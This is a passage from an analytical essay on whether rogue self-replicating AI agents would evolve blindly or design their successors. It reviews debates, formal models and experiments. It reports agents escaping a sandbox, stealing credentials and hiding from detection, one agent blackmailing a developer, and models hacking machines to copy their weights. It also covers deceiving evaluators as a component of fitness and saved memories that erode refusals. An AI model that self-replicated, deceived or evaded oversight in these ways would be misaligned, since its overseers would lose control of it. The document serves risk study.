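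Boudry's claim is too strong. Drexler says companies deploy systems according to how well they serve and please people, so a model that flatters its users convincingly may well influence which models a company builds next. A deployed model therefore does have a feedback loop, through human approval. Drexler worries about this loop more than about survival drives, and compares it to social media algorithms, which produced addiction and polarisation after companies tuned them for engagement. Boudry would call it domestication, and compare it to spaniels, whose floppy ears spread because people find them cute.

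The loop would be direct for a rogue agent. An agent that deceived a hosting company would keep its server and could go on making copies, and if the copies inherited the tendency to deceive, that tendency would spread. Drexler's argument doesn't rule this out, because he claims only that current development doesn't produce self-preserving systems by default, and he accepts that some conditions could. He adds that anyone who thinks capable AI inevitably becomes dangerous must show that all designs do, so sceptics need only show that some safe designs exist. That is a fair reply to a claim about all capable AI, but a rogue population could start from a single unsafe design even if many safe ones existed.

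One of Boudry's readers objected that AI agents had already shown "functional self-preservation". The reader cited an incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents stole credentials and moved between short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. If the reader is right, self-preserving behaviour can arise without wild selection. It would be evidence of Boudry's feedback loop only if agents that behaved this way left more copies of themselves than other agents did, and the copies inherited the tendency.

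### The PNAS exchange

In 2026 Boudry condensed his objections to *Evolvable AI* into a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in July. In the letter, Boudry mainly argued that *Evolvable AI* had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the essay he drew the letter from, Boudry answers their warning about breeding AI for cognitive ability by pointing out that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. It is less reassuring about agents that write code and rent servers, because those skills, unlike chess, could help an agent copy itself.

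Some argue that many independent users copying open-weight models amounts to ecology. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and that this was still breeding. He thinks the many breeders of AI are less likely to converge on one selfish type because they want different things. But breeders with different goals can still favour some of the same traits. A spammer, a blackmailer and a thief would want agents for different jobs, but all three would keep the versions that hosting companies failed to remove.

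In their reply, Müller and colleagues repeated that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and so can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this, but says it was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. The comparison holds for traits that breeders can observe, but a capable AI system, unlike a dog, might recognise a test and behave better while it lasts.

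Suppose 10% of candidate models have a dangerous tendency and tests catch 80% of those. Copying only the models that pass would reduce the dangerous share to about 2.2%. If the remaining dangerous models passed by luck, a second round would reduce the share to 0.4%. But if they passed by hiding the tendency, and their successors inherit both the tendency and the hiding, a second round with the same tests would leave the share at 2.2%.

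*The Selfish Machine* had already considered the possibility that an AI could hide its motives from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, since an AI would already need some selfishness to want to hide it. They also say that a Darwinian version would require selfishness to grow over many generations without designers noticing and responding. They leave open that deceptive AI could arise in some other way and cause a catastrophe, but they don't count that as natural selection. Imitation of human text could supply the initial selfishness, and selection would then only have to preserve it.

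Müller and colleagues argued that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training, and cited an *IEEE Spectrum* report about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares undying love only appears to be in love. He says they learned from human writing and continue a story about a rogue AI the way such stories usually go. He also notes that AI companies retrain models that behave badly, which means deception has so far reduced the models' fitness. Boudry's distinction matters for predicting what a model will do next, but it makes little difference to the person being blackmailed, and he concedes that the appearance of deception can be "worrying enough".

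Boudry's later essay doesn't discuss the self-copying tests that the reply cited, but it endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

Boudry disputes the appeal to precaution. In his view, the precautionary principle accounts for the possible harm from a new technology but neglects the harm from doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution, and some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, even though COVID caused far more of them. He accepts that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the principle, makes an exception for risks that are truly catastrophic and irreversible. But he doubts that AI experts understand goals and interests well enough to judge such risks without help from psychologists and biologists. This objection doesn't apply well to his three opponents, since two of them are biologists.

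A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would sacrifice few obvious benefits, which may be why Boudry can reject the precautionary principle and still support the ban. Müller and his colleagues want complete control over AI copying, which could sacrifice much more if it meant restricting open-weight models.

The original paper also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have bred AI throughout its existence. Müller and his colleagues replied that they had meant that all conceivable routes to a new animal-borne disease were known in advance and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts this too, since many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He thinks it will be equally hard to predict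 which feral AIs would cause trouble. If he is right, defenders can't delay acting until they have identified the dangerous ones, which strengthens the case for keeping any from getting loose.

### How near the danger is and how much breeding protects

Both sides agree that AI reproducing in the wild without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry writes in Quillette that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. He thinks self-replicating AI will plausibly get loose at some point, by accident or through malice. He disagrees with Müller and his colleagues about how soon a dangerous form could evolve and whether it would threaten civilisation. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses, in which docile AI systems help hunt the feral ones.

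His estimates of the time needed vary widely. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he says a desire for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection unless somebody programmed it in. In *What Does AI Want?* he puts it at millions of rounds. At one generation a day, a thousand generations would take less than three years and a million about 2,700. Both estimates concern drives that evolve from nothing. Selection among existing variants can be much faster, as in the earlier example where hard-to-detect agents took over after three shutdown campaigns.

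Current AI breeding could protect people by leaving AI systems poorly equipped to survive outside human control, and by leaving any that escape fairly docile. There is some evidence for both effects in domesticated species. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants turn feral, finds that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive in nature. Yet many domestic species have gone feral anyway. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they keep the curled tails and short jaws that breeders gave them and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. The reader expects feral AI to keep much of its docility in the same way.

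For AI, this inherited docility would lie mostly in the weights, so how long it lasts depends on whether a lineage can change them. Agents that copied only their text and queried a company's model would keep whatever restraint the company had trained into it, and the company could retrain the model or cut off their access. But agents running an open-weight model would lose that restraint as soon as they switched to a version with the safeguards removed.

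## The case that agents would design their successors rather than evolve blindly

An agent that replaces its model with one without safeguards makes a design decision that affects every copy it produces afterward. On the third view of rogue populations, capable agents would make most decisions about their successors deliberately. An agent that understood itself well enough could work out which traits its successors need, build them in and inspect the result before running it. Useful changes would then appear within a generation, without depending on chance copying errors, and few harmful ones would get through. The arguments for this view come from decision theory and mathematics and mostly concern idealised reasoners.

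Today's agents have part of the skill needed to design their successors. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, reports that language models routinely train on data they generated themselves and rewrite their own scaffolding. This doesn't show whether they would use that skill to keep their goals fixed.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

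In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that agents would design their successors rather than evolve blindly. He argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. An agent deciding whether to change its utility function can judge the change only by its current one, and by that standard a future self with different goals will usually do worse.

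In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious agent, could give it the goal of burning them. Since the agent wants books to exist, it would try to prevent such a change. It would also study itself closely before editing its code, because a mistake that altered its goals could spoil everything it did afterward.

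Omohundro points out in the lecture that competition and natural selection act only on weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, while an agent that examines itself can also remove weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. For instance, a rogue agent designing its successors could read a hosting company's terms and arrange payment before any copy lost its server over an unpaid bill. This is a good reason to expect design to work faster than blind selection wherever agents can foresee the problem.

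Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that rational agents will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent might have an odd utility function that rewards changing it. An agent might also delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more likely to matter in a population of rivals. An agent could give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at its own expense, and then show the change to others as a deterrent. A rational agent could therefore have strategic reasons to build successors with goals different from its own.

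The argument also requires an agent to judge changes by its current goals. An agent that cared only about how satisfied its future self would be might welcome a change to goals that are easier to achieve. The agent must also know what determines its goals. A language-model agent's goals depend on its weights, instructions and accumulated memory rather than on a separate utility function, so it could keep its instruction file unchanged and still behave differently after switching models.

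### Trusting a successor

An agent that wanted to preserve its goals would need a way to tell whether a proposed successor shared them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if each agent in a chain of successors passes it to the next.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action meets some standard, such as being safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor worth building will do things its parent couldn't predict. The parent therefore needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out the obvious version of this argument. Roughly, a formal system can prove "if this statement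 is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. As a result, the parent can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, and a long chain of successors would get weaker at every step.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Updateless decision theory tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. They prove that two versions of this theory tile under certain assumptions.

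In the first version, the agent chooses one plan covering every situation it might meet. If outcomes depend only on its behavior, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can decide everything in advance. In the second version, the agent decides case by case, which is more realistic, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself.

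They illustrate the failure with an agent that chooses twice between a red and a green button and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other self presses green, red has the higher expected payoff, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. A rogue agent and its copy could make a similar mistake when they can't communicate. To prove that the second version tiles, Demski and his colleagues first assume that such traps don't arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

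These theorems describe what an agent would prefer and assume that self-modifications always work as intended, so they don't show that an agent would avoid changing its goals by accident. An agent that couldn't prove its successor trustworthy would have to test it, and its tests, like those of human breeders, could miss rare failures and hidden tendencies.

### Stopping change by exact copying

An agent could avoid the problem of trust by making exact copies of itself. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make it possible to perfectly preserve detailed values far into the future. They also argue that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

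Part of the case rests on digital error correction, which is already routine. A simple method is to keep three copies of a file and settle any disagreement by majority vote. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A 50-kilobyte personality file contains 400,000 bits, so a single copy would have about a 33% chance of picking up at least one error. With three copies, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least two of them, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the file is about one in 800,000. More copies or more frequent checks would lower it further.

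A lineage that copied itself this accurately would produce almost no new variation for selection to act on. But storing a goal exactly doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss why AGI goals might drift, how an institution would interpret its stored goals and verify that its agents were loyal, and whether it could withstand natural disasters and hostile actors. A few agents on rented servers would be in a much weaker position than such an institution.

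Exact copying would also make a rogue lineage easier to catch. Once a defender had found one copy, a digital fingerprint of its files would identify all the others. A lineage could try to keep its goals fixed and vary everything else. That would work well if the goals sat in a separate file that every version interpreted the same way, but language-model agents don't separate their goals from everything else so cleanly.

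### Selection among designers

Even if every agent passed on its goals unchanged, selection would still act on a population whose agents differed in goals or design skill. A lineage whose goal was to spend its money on more servers would probably outgrow one whose goal was to give the money away, even though neither goal changed. In the Price equation, perfect preservation sets the transmission term to zero and leaves the selection term unchanged. Locking in goals therefore stops evolution within each lineage and makes the differences between lineages more heritable.

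Selection for design skill can favour quite different agents from selection for present success. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues examined coding agents that edit their own codebases. The systems they studied grow a tree of modified agents and favour those that score best on programming tests. They found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. To measure that potential, they drew on the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Their systems belong to the breeder scenario, but the same mismatch could occur among rogue agents.

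In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that unrestrained evolution among future intelligent beings could gradually eliminate everything people value, and that under some conditions only a policy binding the whole population could prevent this. If only some beings restrained themselves, the rest would multiply faster and eventually outnumber them.

Enforcing restraint on everyone would take a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain. Rogue agents would be badly placed to create one because they would be hiding from defenders, and so to some extent from one another, and would have few ways to punish an agent that broke the rules. People could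 impose the restraint instead, which is what Müller and his colleagues want when they ask for complete control over AI reproduction.

Bostrom assumes that restraint puts a lineage at a disadvantage. If the fastest-growing agents also drew the most attention, restraint might help a lineage survive, and it could then spread without anyone enforcing it.

### Harris's tree of designs

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has modeled mathematically how selection acts on programs that design their successors. In biology, mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, so a population wanders around a landscape of possible genomes. Harris replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. He treats returning to an earlier design as impossible because there are so many possible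 programs. A program that fits in one terabyte could take any of about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 forms, though almost all would crash or do nothing.

The model has two ingredients. The design matrix *Q* gives the probability that each program will propose each possible successor, so that *Q*<sub>nm</sub> is the probability that program *m* proposes program *n*. The fitness *f*<sub>m</sub> is the amount of computing that people allocate to the descendants of program *m*. If *y*<sub>m</sub>(t) is the quantity of program *m* in generation *t*, then

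*y*<sub>n</sub>(t + 1) = Σ *Q*<sub>nm</sub> *f*<sub>m</sub> *y*<sub>m</sub>(t)

where the sum runs over every program *m*. People control *f* in this model, because they own the computers. They don't control *Q*, because what a program proposes depends on its code.

Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has a total quantity *Z*(s) of descendants after *s* generations, the lineage exponent is the limit of *Z*(s)<sup>1/s</sup> as *s* grows, if that limit exists. It equals the geometric mean, over the generations, of the lineage's average fitness. A lineage whose average fitness alternated between 2 and 0.5 would have an exponent of 1, because doubling and then halving leaves its size unchanged, even though the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

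A lineage that starts out less fit can still win if it keeps designing better successors. For example, two lineages might each start with half the population. Agents in the first always leave an average of 1.10 copies. Agents in the second start at 1.05, but each generation designs successors that leave 0.001 more copies than their parents did. The second lineage would be less fit in each of the first 50 generations and shrink to about 24% of the population, but it would recover to half after 102 generations and reach 96% after 150.

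A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because all the descendant's offspring also count as the ancestor's. When every exponent exists, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, a process Harris calls winnowing.

Fitness need not rise, however. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches, in which each program proposes exactly one successor. The programs could get steadily worse until their fitness approached zero, and selection couldn't prevent this because there would never be two designs to choose between. The same could happen to a population descended from one agent that always replaced itself with a single new version. In other trees, fitness may fall for a while because a worse design is a necessary step towards a better one.

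### The binary tree

Harris's main worked example starts from a program with a fitness of 1. Every program has two equally likely possible successors, one fitter than its parent and the other less fit by the same amount. The first redesign changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8 and so on. The second generation therefore contains programs with fitnesses of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. No program reaches 2, but a line that always takes the better branch gets arbitrarily close to it.

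The figures below follow from applying his equation to the first few generations.

| Generation | Highest fitness | Average fitness | Share descended from the better first successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.45 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.55 | 96% |

In this tree, a program's lineage exponent is the limit that the fitness of its best line of descendants approaches. The original program and its better successor both have an exponent of 2. The worse successor has an exponent of 1, since its descendants can get close to a fitness of 1 but never reach it. The program with a fitness of 1.25 makes up 37.5% of the second generation and is exactly as fit as the average, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5, so their share of the population will also shrink toward zero. Only the line that took the better branch every time has a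 lasting share.

The designers in this example have no skill. Each is as likely to produce a worse successor as a better one, so only selection raises average fitness. Because the changes also get smaller, later redesigns can never make up for an early mistake. A rogue agent that could replace a bad component with a good one could recover from such a mistake.

### When fitness is sure to rise

Harris finds a condition, which he calls η-locking, that guarantees a better outcome. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only produces more locked copies of itself. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

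To illustrate the proof, suppose η is 5% and the limit on fitness is 2. Even for the fittest unlocked programs, 5% of offspring are locked, so the unlocked population can multiply by at most 0.95 × 2, or 1.9, each generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 will outgrow it, and one with a fitness of 1.99 will outgrow that. Such lines must eventually appear, because programs with fitnesses arbitrarily close to the limit are reachable and each produces locked copies.

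A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. With the same numbers, this guarantees a long-run geometric mean of only 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, and average fitness may fluctuate forever. The guarantee is much weaker because most of a good successor's own offspring may be less fit than it is, which can't happen with a locked copy.

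Under η-locking with a limit on fitness, locked copies take over the population, and agents that keep redesigning themselves become a vanishing minority. The result is a population of clones, much as in the lock-in that Finnveden and his colleagues describe. Without a limit on fitness, the locked copies may not take over, because a new design can be so much fitter than all earlier ones that it far outnumbers the locked lines. If many of its successors are duds, a large part of the population may be unfit at any given time.

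High fitness also doesn't make a population safe. Harris considers a case in which one badly misaligned program is enough to cause a catastrophe. The share of such programs could then fall toward zero while the expected harm remained enormous.

### Deception as part of fitness

Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from its real capability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes the two vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking with a limit on fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values. If capability could contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.5, the population would approach a total fitness of 2, reachable only by maximising both. Fully deceptive programs that started as 1% of the population would outnumber equally capable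 honest ones after about 16 generations.

The independence of the two parts matters more than adding them together, since multiplying them would also put the highest fitness where both are at their maximum. If elaborate deception slowed an agent down, or if people deleted every agent they caught deceiving them, the fittest design might be a fairly honest one. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated measures of performance instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the measures, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

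### Applying the model to rogue agents

Harris wrote about AI systems that run on computing resources people control. Among rogue agents, survival would determine fitness, and *f* would become the expected number of surviving copies. His equations would still apply, because they don't depend on how fitness is determined. His remedy for deception wouldn't work, because nobody could set tests that rogue agents had to pass.

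The guarantee that fitness will rise is also much less secure for rogue agents. Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, but a rogue agent's would change with server prices, the number of rivals and defenders' methods. A locked copy that did well in March might fail in April because a hosting company had learned to recognise it.

His results also describe shares of the population rather than its total size, so a design could take over a population that was dying out. The model leaves out chance, which could wipe out a skilled designer while only one copy of it existed.

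Harris lists several other omissions. His programs don't communicate, form coalitions, adjust their designs in response to one another or to people, merge their code, or reuse parts of earlier systems. Rogue agents might do all of these things. An agent that read about a new detection method could design its next successor to avoid it, which would make deliberate design more powerful than it is in the model. Agents could also break the rule that a descendant's exponent never exceeds its ancestor's, because a failing lineage could recover by copying a rival's design. The model establishes that selection and design can operate together, but it can't predict how much each would contribute in a real population.

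### Whether goals last over many successors

The strongest version of the design view depends on agents keeping their goals through many rounds of self-editing, which researchers could test. In an isolated environment, they could give an agent a goal and let it rewrite its instructions, memory and scaffold. The agent would then build a successor, which would build another, for a hundred generations. Researchers could check whether each successor still pursued the original goal by testing it on a fixed set of tasks that the agents couldn't see or edit. If every agent left one successor, selection between lineages would play no part, and any change would come from the agents' redesigns. In a second set of runs, researchers could let more successful agents leave more successors, then compare the results to measure how much selection added.

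The agents would have to pass on their goals very reliably. If each had a 99% chance of passing on its goal intact, only about 37% of lineages would keep it through all hundred generations. At 99.9%, about 90% would. A short test could easily miss the difference, since after ten generations about 90% of the less reliable lineages and 99% of the more reliable ones would still have their original goal. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with changes of model.

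## What a rogue agent could pass on to its copies

Where an agent stored its goal would partly determine whether the goal survived a hundred redesigns. A goal written in an instruction file would pass unchanged to any copy that received the file, while a habit learned in training would pass only to copies that received the weights.

The table sets out the main channels. Most entries follow from how the files work, since nobody has measured inheritance in a rogue population.

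| Channel | What can vary | How faithfully a copy inherits it | Cost of a change | Blind or directed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy of the weights | Nothing | Perfectly | No change occurs; each copy costs a large file transfer and a machine that can run the model | Neither |
| Fine-tuned weights | Behaviour and knowledge | Perfectly, once the agent saves the new file | A training run, much cheaper for an adapter than for a whole model | Directed, with blind side effects |
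| Merged weights | The mix of abilities from several models | Perfectly once saved, though each source model contributes only part | Arithmetic on the files, plus testing | Directed choice of models, partly blind result |
| Compressed weights | The precision of the numbers | Mostly; the file can't restore the lost precision | One short computing job | Directed towards a smaller file, blind in what it loses |
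| Distilled weights | Whatever the parent's outputs fail to convey | In part | Days of computing even for a very small model | Directed aim, blind losses |
| Scaffold code | Tools and ways of working | Perfectly, though its value depends on the model | Minutes to hours of editing and testing | Mostly directed |
| Prompts | Instructions and personality | The text perfectly, its effect only with a similar model | One request to a model | Either |
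| Memory files | Notes and lessons | Perfectly if the copy gets the files, otherwise not at all | Almost nothing, since notes build up during work | Deliberate notes with unforeseen effects |
| Skills and tools from other agents | Abilities from unrelated lineages | Perfectly, once installed | A download and a check | Directed choice, with hidden flaws |

Changing text is much easier than changing weights, so most heritable differences among rogue agents would probably begin as edits to prompts, notes and code. An agent that relied on a company's model could pass on traits only through the last four channels.

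### Exact copies of the weights

The best evidence that a model can copy its own weights comes from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026). Palisade told models to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies there. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 6% to 19% of runs, depending on the set-up, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were copying Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 would have succeeded in 6% of runs.

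These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times in the main test, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to about 7%. The same adjustment lowers GPT-5.4's rate to 15% and Claude Opus 4.6's to 73%. The same weights refused in some runs and complied in others, so two agents can behave differently without passing the difference on to their copies.

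Some copies made further copies. For Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each round used a different target, so the fall doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. At 19%, an agent would need about five attempts on average to produce one copy. A copy counted as a success once it answered requests, so the results don't show how many copies would have lasted a week on their machines while someone tried to remove them.

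The copies also had little heritable variation for selection to act on. Each Qwen copy received its parent's weights, scaffold and prompt, and the study didn't measure any heritable differences between them. Heredity was weak in the Claude runs too, because the copies were Qwen models and didn't inherit whatever made Claude good at the task. If they had tried to spread further, they would presumably have done about as well as Qwen does.

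Earlier tests covered parts of the same process. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which the model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the destination machine. *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested four abilities separately: obtaining weights, installing them elsewhere, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Every model failed the identity check that banks and similar services use, and the models struggled to set up copies that would keep running. According to AISI, a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it can.

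Outside experts found the Palisade result less alarming than it sounds. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence compared it to automated cyber intrusion rather than machine life. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "a worm with a planner attached". The models did not replicate on their own initiative, and the machines they attacked had obvious weaknesses. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably attract attention. Watkins thinks criminals using AI agents are the more realistic danger.

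The objection about size applies only to agents that carry their weights. Casanova-Mazet puts the file the agent copied at about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times the size of the 50-kilobyte bundle of text that defines an OpenClaw-style agent.

### Altered weights

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, produces heredity in Godfrey-Smith's sense. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that fine-tuned models from the same family tree on Hugging Face resembled each other more than random pairs did, though the resemblance weakened as more generations separated them. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found the same pattern in small image-recognition models. Their similarity to their ancestor fell with each round of fine-tuning but was still detectable after several. In both studies, people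 chose which models to train further.

Random changes to weights work much less well. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze let tiny models of about 10,000 weights copy and mutate themselves, and gave more offspring to those that did better at a simple game. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57–60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations broke their copying code. Twelve populations survived by disabling their own mutation. Much larger models might tolerate random changes better, but a rogue agent that could fine-tune its weights would have little reason to change them at random.

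Distillation trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, so a rogue agent could use it to produce offspring of a different size or design. Hintze's paper tested it on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in general use. Training on 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) of the parent's output took about two days on a rented data-centre graphics card. The child learned to reproduce its parent's self-copying program almost perfectly, but on standard tests its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. In a separate test, a much smaller model learned to copy out 100 facts word for word but couldn't answer any questions about them until it was trained on the answers. Offspring can therefore inherit text without inheriting the ability it describes.

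Distillation is also a poor option for today's rogue agents because models small enough to distil with little compute aren't capable enough to organise the process. The smallest model that wrote a working self-copying program in Hintze's tests had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

Compression matters mainly because it would let a copy run on a cheaper machine. If Casanova-Mazet's figure refers to Qwen3.5-122B, the model's file already used about one byte per parameter, half as much as the common 16-bit format. A lineage that kept compressing its weights would pass any damage on to every descendant. If the model was open-weight, the lineage could undo the damage by downloading the original again, but it would lose any useful fine-tuning.

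The most practical way to evolve weights would probably be to copy them exactly and then fine-tune the copy on material the lineage had collected. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and considers it the main remaining route for large models, but he didn't test it.

### Scaffold code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can accumulate useful changes to their code while their weights stay fixed. The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks a parent agent from its archive. The parent reads its own test records, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

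After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to attempt a problem several times and choose the best result. One run took about two weeks and produced a new agent roughly every four hours, including testing.

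The improvements also worked with models other than the one used during the run, which matters because a rogue agent might have to switch to a cheaper model. The evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%, but raised o3-mini's only from 23% to 33%. A lineage could therefore keep an advantage in its code after changing models, though the size of that advantage might change a lot.

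The rule for choosing parents differs from selection in the wild. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but it never reaches zero, so weak lineages have time to recover. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, a setback that might have ended the line in an open environment. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the agents improved less. A rogue lineage could store old versions cheaply, but it would need spare money and computers to try them again.

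Later systems pass on more of the improvement process. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a problem. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the code an agent can modify includes the procedure it uses to modify itself. A copy could then inherit better tools and a better way of designing its own successors, the kind of skill that selection favors in Harris's model.

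### Prompts

Selection can act on agents' prompts even when their code and weights don't change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' software replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a highly profitable agent's prompt.

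Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers. In another market, which charged agents for every token they wrote, output fell by almost half and accuracy dropped to 10%. This second market had no penalty for mistakes, and agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of this market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

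Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the payment rules, so the variation was blind, but it was still biased. In a control group where removal was random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the model tended to write longer and more careful prompts whether or not those prompts earned more. Among rogue agents, a similar bias could change every lineage in the same direction without selection.

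Pilgrim and colleagues' result shows that a few sentences of inherited text can produce large differences in behaviour even when every agent has the same weights. It doesn't show that rogue agents would evolve as these agents did, because the researchers chose the markets and the copying rule. Some prompts might also spread from one agent to another without either agent copying itself.

### Memory, tools and unplanned changes

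An agent can change in unintended ways as it gathers experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution when it leads to harm. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out steps).

The memory results are the most relevant to heredity. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems and saved the strategies that helped. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but refused only 54.4% when researchers supplied the saved strategies along with the requests. A copy given the same notes would presumably refuse fewer of these requests too, even with weights identical to the original's.

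Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In another test, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It soon began giving refunds freely because it had associated them with good ratings. In a rogue lineage, one such memory could spread to every later copy.

The agent's model and workflow changed as well. Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. One automatically improved workflow cut an agent's refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%, because it generated several answers and picked the most detailed one, which was sometimes the most harmful.

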